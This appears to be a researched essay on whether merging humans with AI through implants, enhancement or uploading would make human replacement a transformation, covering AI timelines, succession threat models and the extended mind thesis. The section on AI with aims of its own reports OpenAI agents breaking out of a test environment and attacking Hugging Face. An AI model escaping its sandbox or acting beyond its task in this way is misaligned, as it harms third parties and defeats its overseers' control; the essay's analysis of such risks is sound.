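# Merging with AI: would brain implants, enhancement and mind uploading make human replacement a transformation rather than a loss?

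## What would it mean for humans to merge with AI?

In debates about the future of AI, merger means joining human minds with AI, by any method, so closely that the two no longer count as separate parties. A person who asks a chatbot for advice has not merged with it in any obvious way, since either could carry on without the other. Someone whose brain exchanged signals with an AI all day, so that neither she nor anyone else could tell which of them had reached a decision, would be a much better candidate. So would someone whose mind ran on a computer among the AI systems there. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, has reportedly said that he wants humans "to achieve a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", and according to an article in The Conversation, the company aims to keep people from being "left behind" as technology advances. The idea draws on transhumanism,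 an older movement whose members want to use science and technology to radically enhance human abilities and deliberately steer human evolution.

Succession is the passing of the leading role in the world from humans to AI systems or other non-human minds. Some people want this to happen. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a New York symposium about building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that humans would be glad to hand the world over to it, even if humanity then died out. But succession could also happen without anyone wanting it. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives its author's views and not the company's, the cause is ordinary market competition. If a company's AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than rival firms' staff, even when those staff use AI too, human managers only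 slow the company down. Its owners then have a strong reason to give the AI systems control. If every industry does the same, humans lose their leading role in the economy and perhaps, later, in politics.

This worry isn't limited to people who dislike the technology. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI lab told her he could see no future for humanity other than permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. It wasn't his preferred outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

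Suppose that in 2150 the minds in charge of the world are far more capable than any human alive now, and that most of them live in computers. In one history, AI companies built those minds from scratch while humanity dwindled or became irrelevant. In another, many of them started out as people, remember their human childhoods, and changed gradually. An observer who looked only at who held power in 2150 might not be able to tell the two histories apart. Most of us would call the first a loss, but the second is arguable, since humanity may have grown into something else, as a child grows into an adult. Supporters of merger say that if succession has to happen, we should want it to happen the second way.

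The philosopher Émile Torres writes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that many technologists who reject handing the world over to AI still want posthumans to take over from our biological species, as long as these are "transformed versions" of human beings. A posthuman is a being descended from humans, by change or by design, whose abilities far exceed the human range. Torres, a critic of this outlook, thinks it is more common in Silicon Valley than plain successionism, which favors the handover to AI. The rest of this report is about whether being "transformed versions" of humans is enough to make our replacement a transformation rather than a loss.

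"Merging" needs a strict definition because people use the word loosely. One researcher from a major AI company told a Vox reporter that he could accept the end of humanity because companies had trained the AIs on human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. That would be inheritance rather than merging, because no human mind would have joined with an AI.

### The three routes

A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by recording brain activity, stimulating it, or both. Noland Arbaugh, who lost the use of his limbs in a diving accident, received Neuralink's implant in January 2024. Its electrodes pick up the firing of neurons in the part of his brain that plans movement. Software learns which patterns go with which intended movements and moves a cursor on a screen, which he has used to play chess. This is remarkable for him but still a long way from merger,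 because the signal carries little more than where he wants the cursor to go. To blur the line between a person and an AI, an implant would have to carry something closer to thoughts, in both directions.

Cognitive enhancement means raising memory, attention or reasoning above a healthy person's level through drugs, genetics, devices or other means. A modest example is modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy and some healthy people take to stay alert and concentrate for longer. Selecting or editing embryos for higher intelligence would take longer to have an effect because the children would have to grow up. Enhancement alone isn't quite merger, since the enhanced person remains separate from the AI. But its advocates hope that radical enhancement, which would take abilities far beyond anything humans have had, could let people keep up with AI systems or join them later on more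 equal terms.

Mind uploading leaves the biological brain behind. It starts from whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's structure and activity closely enough to behave as that brain would. Emulation becomes uploading when its aim is for the person to go on living in the computer. Uploading could follow either of two quite different procedures, and many of the philosophical problems depend on which one is meant.

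With scan-and-copy, technicians would preserve a brain, most likely at or just after death, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software would then trace every neuron from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a complete map of the brain's neurons and their connections. Researchers would add what they know about how each kind of cell behaves and start the model running. They have already mapped the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. If the procedure worked, something would wake up in the computer with the dead person's memories, and the technicians could wake up a second copy in the same way.

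In gradual replacement, surgeons or tiny machines would swap the parts of a living person's brain for artificial ones step by step, with each new part taking in and sending out the same signals as the tissue it replaced. A cochlear implant does something faintly similar at the edge of the nervous system, where it stands in for damaged cells of the inner ear by stimulating the auditory nerve directly. Nobody can do this for the brain itself, and gradual replacement exists mainly as a thought experiment. Its appeal is that there is no moment at which one person stops and a copy starts. The end product could be identical, part for part, to the result of scan-and-copy, and people disagree sharply about whether the different path to it matters.

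Uploading also requires a distinction between emulation and simulation, because a machine can imitate a person very well without reproducing anything about how the person works. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, published an account of a new roadmap for brain emulation. Its project lead, Max Schons, says, "Emulation means I'm replicating the very architecture that gave rise to the behavior". He says large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are brain simulators in a sense because they can replicate certain aspects of human behaviour, but they don't process information with the architecture that a human brain uses.

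Damage would show the difference between a brain emulation and a language model. If someone disabled the part of an emulation that corresponds to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories, the emulation should start to forget its recent conversations, much as a patient with the same injury would. A language model has no corresponding part to disable. So a chatbot trained on every letter and email a woman ever wrote would be a simulation of her writing, not an upload of her in this sense, even if it could fool her friends. Whether an emulation of her brain would be her is a harder question, but it is at least a candidate.

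### How much time there is

Superhuman AI, meaning AI that does nearly all cognitive work better than the best humans, may arrive before any of the three routes is ready. If it arrives long before anyone can merge with it, merging can't be how humans keep their place, though AI systems might later offer it to them. Forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive now differ by more than twenty years.

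The shortest prominent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, two members gave median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In November the group moved its forecasts much closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The milestone closest to superhuman AI is "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they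 put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

A single document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), did the most to move them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how far Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is using AI to speed up its own research. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. Before the report came out, the chance of an acceleration this large by November was less than 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the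 report, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

I would not lean on 2027 too hard, one might reasonably say, and some people who take the evidence very seriously don't.

Much of the evidence comes from one company, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several use the same few measurements of Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group published in a hurry and warns of possible modelling errors, though it doubts that any would overturn the main conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the update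 and still puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under".

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey, completed in May 2026, of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median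 year was 2047.

The gap between 2027 and 2050 mostly reflects a disagreement about the pace of progress, not different definitions. The institute's bar for skill is, if anything, lower than the AI Futures Project's, since beating the 90th percentile is easier than beating the top experts. The cost limit and the need for a majority of the panel to agree make the panel's date somewhat later. The panel was also forecasting what will happen, whereas the AI Futures Project said in August that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. But the panel's recent record on pace is poor. In the same survey, experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours. A model passed three hours while the survey was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI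 progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. This evidence makes 2050 look late, though it doesn't show that 2027 is right.

The forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, falls between these two. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) concerns a single system that can pass a list of tests. According to a copy of the question under the same title on Manifold, a prediction market, the first test is a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the machine while trying to expose it. In August 2025 the median forecast was July 2032, with the middle half of the probability between late 2027 and the end of 2041. The median was September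 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in late July, according to Metaculus's own list of questions. The crowd's median hardly moved in a year when the AI Futures Project's moved a great deal, but all three readings are older than the METR report.

The deadline for merging with AI may be a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out, rather than the arrival of a particular system. Zvi Mowshowitz lists the time until that point as one of several timelines that people often confuse. It could come after the first superhuman system, or before it if people have already handed over too much control. Uploading looks slow on any of these timelines, since the Allen Institute puts human brain emulation a few decades away. That might be just soon enough if the deadline is distant, but it is far too late if the deadline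 is near, unless AI does the neuroscience. People would then be relying on the systems they had hoped to join as partners. Governments and companies could also gain time by slowing AI down. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from several rival labs but not from Donald Trump or the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

### What would have to be true

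For merger to turn succession into something other than a loss, four things would have to hold:

1. It is possible in time. At least one route has to work in human beings before the point of no return, or else the AI systems that come first have to be willing to hold the door open.
2. The merged can keep up. If the human part of a merged mind only slows the AI part down, the competition that pushes human managers out of companies will push the human part out too.
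3. The person survives. Whoever comes out at the other end has to be conscious, and has to be the person who went in and not a good likeness.
4. The change is chosen. People have to be able to accept or refuse it, and refusing can't mean ruin. A biologist at the New York symposium was keen on merger and told the Vox reporter that only a select group would make it through.

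## Why do supporters say that merger would not be replacement?

Supporters of merger think that all four conditions will hold, or that people can make them hold if they start early enough. They rarely set their case out step by step, but its strongest form turns those conditions into premises:

1. Humans can join with AI by continuous steps, and can do so before AI leaves them behind.
2. Humans who have merged can match AI systems that stand alone.
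3. Each step preserves the person who takes it, and preserves what matters about that person's life.
4. People choose the steps for themselves.

The conclusion is that no separate party displaces humanity. The minds that run the world in the end are humans who have changed.

The first two premises are about power. If both hold, AI systems never get the world to themselves, because equally capable merged humans are there too. The third lets us call those merged humans "us". The fourth matters because somebody could force the change on everyone else. Even if we all survived it, whoever forced it would be a separate party that had taken over.

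Much of the argument's appeal comes from changes humanity has already been through. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball compares AI to writing. He argues that before writing, people could not keep track of their earlier thoughts, so long chains of reasoning were impossible. Writing changed how human minds work, and nobody thinks that literate people replaced humanity. If a link to AI changes how minds work again, on a larger scale, a supporter can ask critics to name the step at which the replacement happened.

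### Who believes which premise

The best-known supporters don't all hold all four premises, and some of them say things that undercut one.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the case early, in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) says that humans inherit both genes and culture, which they pass on through example, language, books and now machines. Culture already holds far more information than genes, he says, and evolves much faster. A fully intelligent robot would let culture continue without any biology, which is why he calls such robots "the children of our minds". In passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s Mind Children*, he foresees a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but says that this is not oblivion.

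So far this is inheritance. Moravec introduces merger for individuals who would be disappointed to watch from the sidelines. In his scene, you lie awake while a robot surgeon places a hand full of microscopic instruments on your exposed brain. The hand scans the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that models them. Electrodes feed the program the same inputs as the tissue, and you and the surgeon compare the outputs of the two until they agree almost perfectly. Once you are satisfied, the program takes over and the surgeon removes the layer. The hand sinks a little deeper and the process repeats, down to the brainstem, without you losing your train of thought. Your old body dies, and your mind gets a new one with a speed setting, which you turn up to 10,000.

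That scene includes three of the four premises, all but premise 1. The patient survives the replacement of each layer, approves it before the surgeon goes on, and comes out thinking ten thousand times faster. But the surgeon is a robot, and by this point in the story machines can already replace humans in every essential task, so AI has left people behind before it helps them catch up. The ending also casts some doubt on premise 3. The patient reduces boredom, adds memory and makes many other changes, and Moravec says "That's life" when friends complain that they are now dealing with something more like the machines than like the human they knew.

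Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularised the term "singularity" for the point at which machine intelligence overtakes humanity and progress becomes impossible to predict. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and an effective merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. On the 2005 book's dates, machines would match humans about sixteen years before the merger is complete, so premise 1 depends on people merging with AI during those years, fast enough to keep up with it.

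Kurzweil's remarks also stretch the other premises. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who chooses not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". That is a choice of a sort, but it satisfies premise 4 only in a narrow sense, if at all. His standard for survival also seems loose. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects a future AI to bring back his dead father from fifty boxes of letters, bills and other papers, DNA that tiny robots would collect at the grave, and the memories of people who knew him. Nobody scanned the father's brain, so the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation. If Kurzweil would accept it as his father, his version of premise 3 requires much less than the unbroken life of Moravec's patient.

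Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, commits most firmly to premise 1. In *The Merge* (2017), he calls the merger a gradual process that has already started, and he leaves its form open, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he still expects it to happen slowly. He imagines that true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces might exist by about 2035, and he expects many people to go on living much as they do now while some decide to "plug in", which is premise 4. He says almost nothing in either essay about whether the person survives, though the 2017 essay describes humans designing "our own descendants", who would normally be different people from us.

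Elon Musk argues for Neuralink in terms of symbiosis and not being left behind, and his case rests mostly on the first two premises. Torres reports his claim that biological intelligence will soon make up less than 1 percent of the intelligence on Earth. If he is right, a brain implant would have to give its owner the use of much of the other 99 percent to keep the owner from falling behind. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in July 2026 both Musk and Altman said the singularity had arrived. That claim is awkward for people who rely on premise 1, because none of the three routes to merger is ready.

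Ball, the most candid of the group about what he doesn't know, writes in Hyperdimensional that augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up with AI, but that nobody has any idea whether it will work. He thinks people should at least try, perhaps with nothing more invasive than a headset or earbuds that read the brain's electrical signals. He also thinks each person has the right to decide. He worries most about whether anyone could really refuse, because those who merge would probably outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so".

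### Avoiding a war and remaining ourselves

Supporters often conflate two arguments. The strategic argument is that merger would prevent a conflict between two species. The evaluative argument is that the successors would be us, so nothing of value would disappear when they took over.

Altman makes the strategic argument in a 2017 essay. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, he reasons, they will fight, so everyone should want "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being. A year earlier he had told *The New Yorker* that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", a remark quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. He was describing a world in which nobody merges, though Truthdig takes him to mean that AI and the merged would enslave whoever refuses to merge. McConaghy starts from the same fear in *Artificial Superintelligence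 and Brain-Computer Interfaces*. His slides set AI's path to superintelligence beside a second path, on which humans become superintelligent as well.

Moravec made the evaluative argument in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview with Platt for *Wired*. He said that robots "will be a continuation of us", and that they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley host who seems to have had something similar in mind. According to one guest's paraphrase, he told a dinner party of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would have to think about having children biologically, since they could upload their consciousness instead.

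Either argument can succeed while the other fails. The Foundation for American Innovation's August 2026 commentary *The Merge We're Not Ready For* compares Altman's single team to the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets. It raises the possibility that merger could fuse people into fewer and fewer persons, and in the extreme case into one. A world with only one mind can't have a war, so the strategic argument would succeed completely, but anyone who valued being a separate person would have lost nearly everything.

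Even if uploading preserved every person perfectly, so that the uploads were still us, they could fight the AI systems or each other. Altman treats conflict as something that breaks out between species, but belonging to one species has never kept humans at peace. If all members cared for one another, as he also proposes, that would keep the peace, but connecting them by cable doesn't guarantee that they would.

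Moravec accepts the evaluative argument without the strategic one. He told Platt that robots working unsupervised in space would evolve beyond anything on Earth and eventually want the planet for themselves. Humanity would not last long, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". This doesn't trouble him, because he sees the robots as our children and expects them to remember us. In his 2017 essay, Altman warns of almost the same outcome, which he wants merger to prevent. He writes that humans could be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

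The strategic argument needs premises 1 and 2, and the evaluative argument relies on premise 3. If an uploaded mind turned out not to be the person who was scanned, the strategic argument would be unaffected, because uploads could keep the peace either way. If human brains turned out to slow AI down, the strategic argument would be seriously weakened. A small community of uploads could still be us in that case, but they wouldn't be running the world. Truthdig's objection that digitised humans would form a new species, so that humanity would avoid extinction only by going extinct, applies only to the evaluative argument. The conclusion that no separate party displaces humanity needs both arguments.

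### An AI with aims of its own

Altman's argument, as Hudson (2017) pointed out soon after the essay appeared, "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". The argument has a problem even if the AI is willing. If the AI has no goals of its own before merger, it is a tool, and there was never a rival species for merger to pacify. If it already shares our goals, someone has solved the alignment problem of getting AI systems to act on what people really want, and humans and AI are on the same team without implants. If its goals differ from ours, merger moves the conflict inside the person without resolving it.

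Some supporters expect AI to have goals that differ from ours. Moravec wrote in 1991 that as machines made more autonomous decisions they would "slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own". But AI may not need purposes of its own to act against people's wishes. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment during an internal evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Brian Jackson, an analyst who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, does not see this as the work of an independent intelligence, because the models were still trying to complete a task that humans had given them. A direct brain link to those agents would not have made a person safer, because the agents could have understood the request perfectly and still carried it out in a way the person would never have allowed.

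Altman's own essays are the best evidence for the objection. In 2017 he cited social media feeds as a sign that the merger had begun, and admitted that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in 2025, he calls the same feeds an example of misaligned AI because they exploit something in the brain that overrides people's long-term preferences. Taken together, the essays imply that the first stage of the merger joined people to a misaligned system, and that the closeness gave it more power over them. In the 2025 essay he recommends solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, and he no longer presents merger as the protection. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains that even here Altman tries to reassure readers that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be.

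Supporters can reply that a close enough connection would change what the AI wants. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if an AI were part of us, its motives would be tied to ours more firmly than programming could tie them. Supporters could add that an AI that felt a person's pain as its own, and stopped working when that person died, would have the same reasons as the person to avoid both. The two halves of a human brain work together, presumably because they share a body, a history and a future. Platt reports that Moravec once proposed cutting the nerve bundle between the two halves of a volunteer's brain and putting a computer in the gap. The computer would monitor the signals until it had learned their code, and then start to add ideas and advice. An AI that developed in this way might have no aims that it hadn't learned from its host.

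This reply is strongest for an AI that forms its aims while linked to people. But companies train a system first and connect people to it afterwards, so any unwanted aims are already there when the link opens. Shared interests are also a weaker safeguard than they seem. An AI that depends on a human host has a reason to keep the host alive and functioning, but no equally strong reason to respect what the host wants, and a two-way link would also let it end a disagreement by changing the host's mind. Strad asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give us full control of it, and doesn't claim to know. A link might help an aligned AI stay aligned, but it is hard to see how it would make a misaligned one safe.

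### Who gains from the argument

Several critics think the argument is popular because it is profitable. Torres says such visions support a story in which AI is inevitable and only today's tech elite can handle it. Mother Jones (2026) argues that slowing AI down would leave "too many trillions on the table", so the moguls dream instead of saving humanity from a disaster they caused themselves. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes many of Altman's statements as closer to "hustles" or "pitches" than to serious thought about the future. Altman has a financial interest in merger, since his startup Merge Labs has raised about $252 million to link human biology with AI, as Waite (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s plan to put AI inside our minds*.

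This is a good reason not to take Altman's word for when the technology will arrive or how well it will work, but it has little bearing on whether the four premises are true. Moravec made his case from a university robotics laboratory, decades before OpenAI existed. Torres reports that Altman has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies, so he seems to mean what he says, though he could still be wrong.

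The charge does more to weaken an assumption behind the strategic argument, that superhuman AI is coming whatever we do. Merger looks like the best option only if that is true. Altman wrote in 2017 that the process "probably cannot be stopped", which in his view left humans to merge or fade away. His list leaves out not building superhuman AI, or building it much more slowly, and the head of an AI company has strong reasons to omit those options.

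One argument for inevitability doesn't depend on anyone's profits. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that to enforce hard limits on AI, governments would have to put every data centre under a global authority, destroy them all, or police the spread of software by force anywhere in the world. Those measures would be drastic, but that doesn't make limits impossible, and the voluntary slowdown that the head of Anthropic has called for would not rely on force.

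## Are people with phones and chatbots already part machine?

Musk and Altman both say that people have already begun to merge with machines. If so, supporters of merger don't have to wait for a working implant. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes Musk as saying that people already have "a digital tertiary layer", meaning their phones, computers and watches. In his picture, the two layers beneath it are the limbic system, a group of deep brain structures involved in emotion and memory, and the cortex, which does most of the reasoning. According to Musk Wiki's *Merging with AI*, an unofficial collection of his statements, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that "you're actually already a cyborg". A brain implant would mainly speed up a connection that now runs through thumbs and a screen.

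In a 2017 essay, Altman writes, "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when," and adds that search engines decide what people think. Musk describes a device that works for its owner, whereas Altman describes one that comes closer to controlling its owner. Both men call this merging, but a person whose phone is part of her mind is in a very different position from one whose phone runs her day.

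### Otto's notebook

Musk's version has a serious argument behind it, the extended mind thesis, which holds that tools outside the skull can be literal parts of a person's mind. Its standard defence is Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998). The paper starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape would fit at all. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most of us would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, and we can't dismiss it just for being outside the skull, because whether that matters is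 the question in dispute.

According to what philosophers call the parity principle, something in the world is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from cognitive processes to beliefs with two museum visitors. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind, since the information was stored where she could use it. They argue that Otto believed it before he looked it up, for the same reason. They then imagine a twin who matches Otto exactly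 from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks to the wrong street. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs even though their brains are identical.

Someone could steal the notebook, but Inga could also get drunk, or a surgeon could tamper with her memory. Reading a page is slower than remembering, but Clark and Chalmers reply with the example of Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain and who still believes what she can retrieve without a struggle. This is a problem for Musk, who thinks bandwidth is what today's phone users lack. If Clark and Chalmers are right, a slow link can be enough, and a fast one wouldn't by itself make a tool part of a person.

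They don't claim that everything mental can spread outwards, and they allow that the brain alone may determine experiences. For beliefs, they pick out four features of Otto's case that make it a clear one:

1. Constant use: he rarely acts on such matters without consulting the notebook.
2. Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic trust: he accepts what he reads without questioning it.
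4. Past acceptance: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are less sure of the fourth, because people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

Clark later made the claim more general. In his book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), he argues that people have always built their minds partly out of tools. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) write in *ChatGPT, extended* that this ability lies at the root of our distinctive success as thinkers. In another 2025 article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark takes the same view of people who work with AI. If he is right, though, people were cyborgs when they first did sums on paper. That supports Musk's word "already" but makes it much less interesting, since a condition as old as writing is little evidence of whether humans will stay joined to superhuman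 AI.

### From a notebook to an agent

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail their test on several counts, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Many people now fit that description. The table below applies the four conditions to Otto's notebook and three newer tools, the last being an AI agent that carries out tasks without waiting for a request.

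| | Constant use | Easy access | Automatic trust | Past acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, Otto wrote every entry |
| Search engine | Yes, for many people | Yes, with a signal | For some things, such as opening hours | Rarely, since most pages are new to the reader |
| Chatbot | Yes, for heavy users | Yes, while the service is running | Only if the user doesn't check | Rarely, since it composes a fresh answer |
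| Agent that acts unprompted | It runs constantly, but the user may not consult it | To its results, less often to its reasons | Possibly, though she may not know what she is trusting | No, since it acts first |

Unlike Otto, most phone owners have a memory that works, and they often look up things they could have recalled. This doesn't seem to affect whether a phone can be part of its owner's mind. Smart and colleagues imagine Inga using a notebook too, and conclude that it would be as much a part of her mind as Otto's is of his, provided that she really relied on it. Similarly, somebody who can do long multiplication in her head may still do it on paper.

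The trust condition causes more trouble, especially for chatbots. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), which came out of a research workshop, describes a shift from producing material to "critical integration", which includes framing the task and assessing the output. A person who does this well treats the chatbot's answer like a colleague's opinion, so the answer fails the trust condition. It meets the condition for someone who pastes it in unread. It would be odd if people could make a fallible machine part of their minds by no longer checking it.

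A chatbot that keeps notes about its user does better, at least as far as the notes go, because she supplied the information and accepted it when she did. In an interview quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, Clark says he expects people to extend their minds "using various forms of more personalized A.I." Writing with a chatbot is harder to classify. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a new category for drawing and writing with generative AI, somewhere between intention and extension. A writer who keeps a program's suggestion for the second half of her sentence didn't quite intend those words, but she didn't look them up in her own records either.

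Agents fail for a different reason, which Smart and colleagues came across in a machine they had built. Digital Andy is a language model that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using 58 of his publications, nearly a million words. An app receives each question, finds the relevant passages, gives them to the model and displays its reply. Otto looks in his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, but the model doesn't look anything up. Smart, the lead author, therefore doubts that the passages are part of the model's extended memory, since one could equally say that the model is part of the app. Not all of his co-authors agree that this matters.

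A person whose agent answers her email and spends her money overnight is in roughly the model's position, because in the morning she receives the results of a process she didn't start. Smart and colleagues allow for a helper who anticipates what Otto will need, so an agent that fetches directions before its user asks might still count. An agent that pursues a goal its user doesn't have is different, because nothing she wants or believes explains what it does, whereas Otto's wants and beliefs explain his walk.

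### Does the mind only use its tools?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa ask, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" Clark's answer, they say, would be that the pencil was coupled to the mathematician. They are mocking the inference that an object is part of a thinker's mind because it interacts closely with the thinker. Nerves interact closely with the muscles they control, but they aren't part of the muscles.

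Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to miscommunication. A defender can point out that a single neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but it belongs to a system that does, and nobody needs to claim more than that for the pencil. This answers the joke, but it doesn't explain what makes something part of a thinking system, like a neuron, rather than just an aid to it, like coffee.

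Adams and Aizawa offer two tests. The first is that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas ink marks mean something only because people have agreed that they do. Clark objects that someone can solve a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles, and that the meaning of the overlap is also a convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention settles what circles on paper mean, but that how a mental image gets its meaning is a separate question. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves open the status of an AI's internal states, since nobody agreed on what those mean.

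Their second test is that brains process information differently from any existing tool. As evidence they list things brains could do and consumer electronics of the time could not, including using language, recognising faces in varied conditions and driving. Machines can now do all of these. The test may still hold, since a language model may produce sentences by quite different means from a brain. But it concerns how existing tools work, and in *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition* the two critics don't dispute that a mind could in principle extend beyond the skull. A phone does badly on this test, but an implant designed to work as neurons do might pass.

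Robert Rupert offers a more modest alternative, the embedded view, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). He thinks the mind stays inside the organism but depends heavily on the things around it. On this view, Otto believes that the address is in his notebook, and he comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street only when he looks. Clark and Chalmers had already considered this explanation and found it needlessly complicated, because we would have to mention the notebook to explain nearly everything Otto does.

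Rupert also finds a dilemma in the fourth condition. If past acceptance is necessary, then the notebook counts only because of something that once happened inside Otto's head, and the head looks special after all. If it isn't necessary, then anyone who trusts what their phone shows them already believes much of the internet, which is absurd. The dilemma is most serious for the devices Musk has in mind, because a phone gives its owner access to billions of pages they have never read. The embedded view seems the better account of search engines and of most chatbot use, though Otto remains a good case for the extended mind.

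The choice between the two views has some practical consequences. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If that is true of Otto, taking his notebook is closer to assault than theft, and a company that can switch off a tool people think with has unusual power over them.

### What people keep when AI does the work

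People who hand work to a tool may lose the ability to do it themselves. Supporters of the extended mind can reply that the ability has only moved from the brain to the tool. Masley argues similarly in *The lump of cognition fallacy* that offloading thought frees up and expands the mind. He concedes that someone could lose a phone and the knowledge stored on it, but points out that they could also lose a piece of their brain.

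Several experiments have measured how well people perform without an AI tool after they have been using one. In a study that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48 percent better on the practice problems than those without one. When everybody then took an exam without AI, the chatbot group did 17 percent worse than students who had practised without a chatbot. A version that gave hints and withheld answers removed most of the harm. The study covered only one school, and the exam came straight after the practice, so it didn't measure what the students knew months later.

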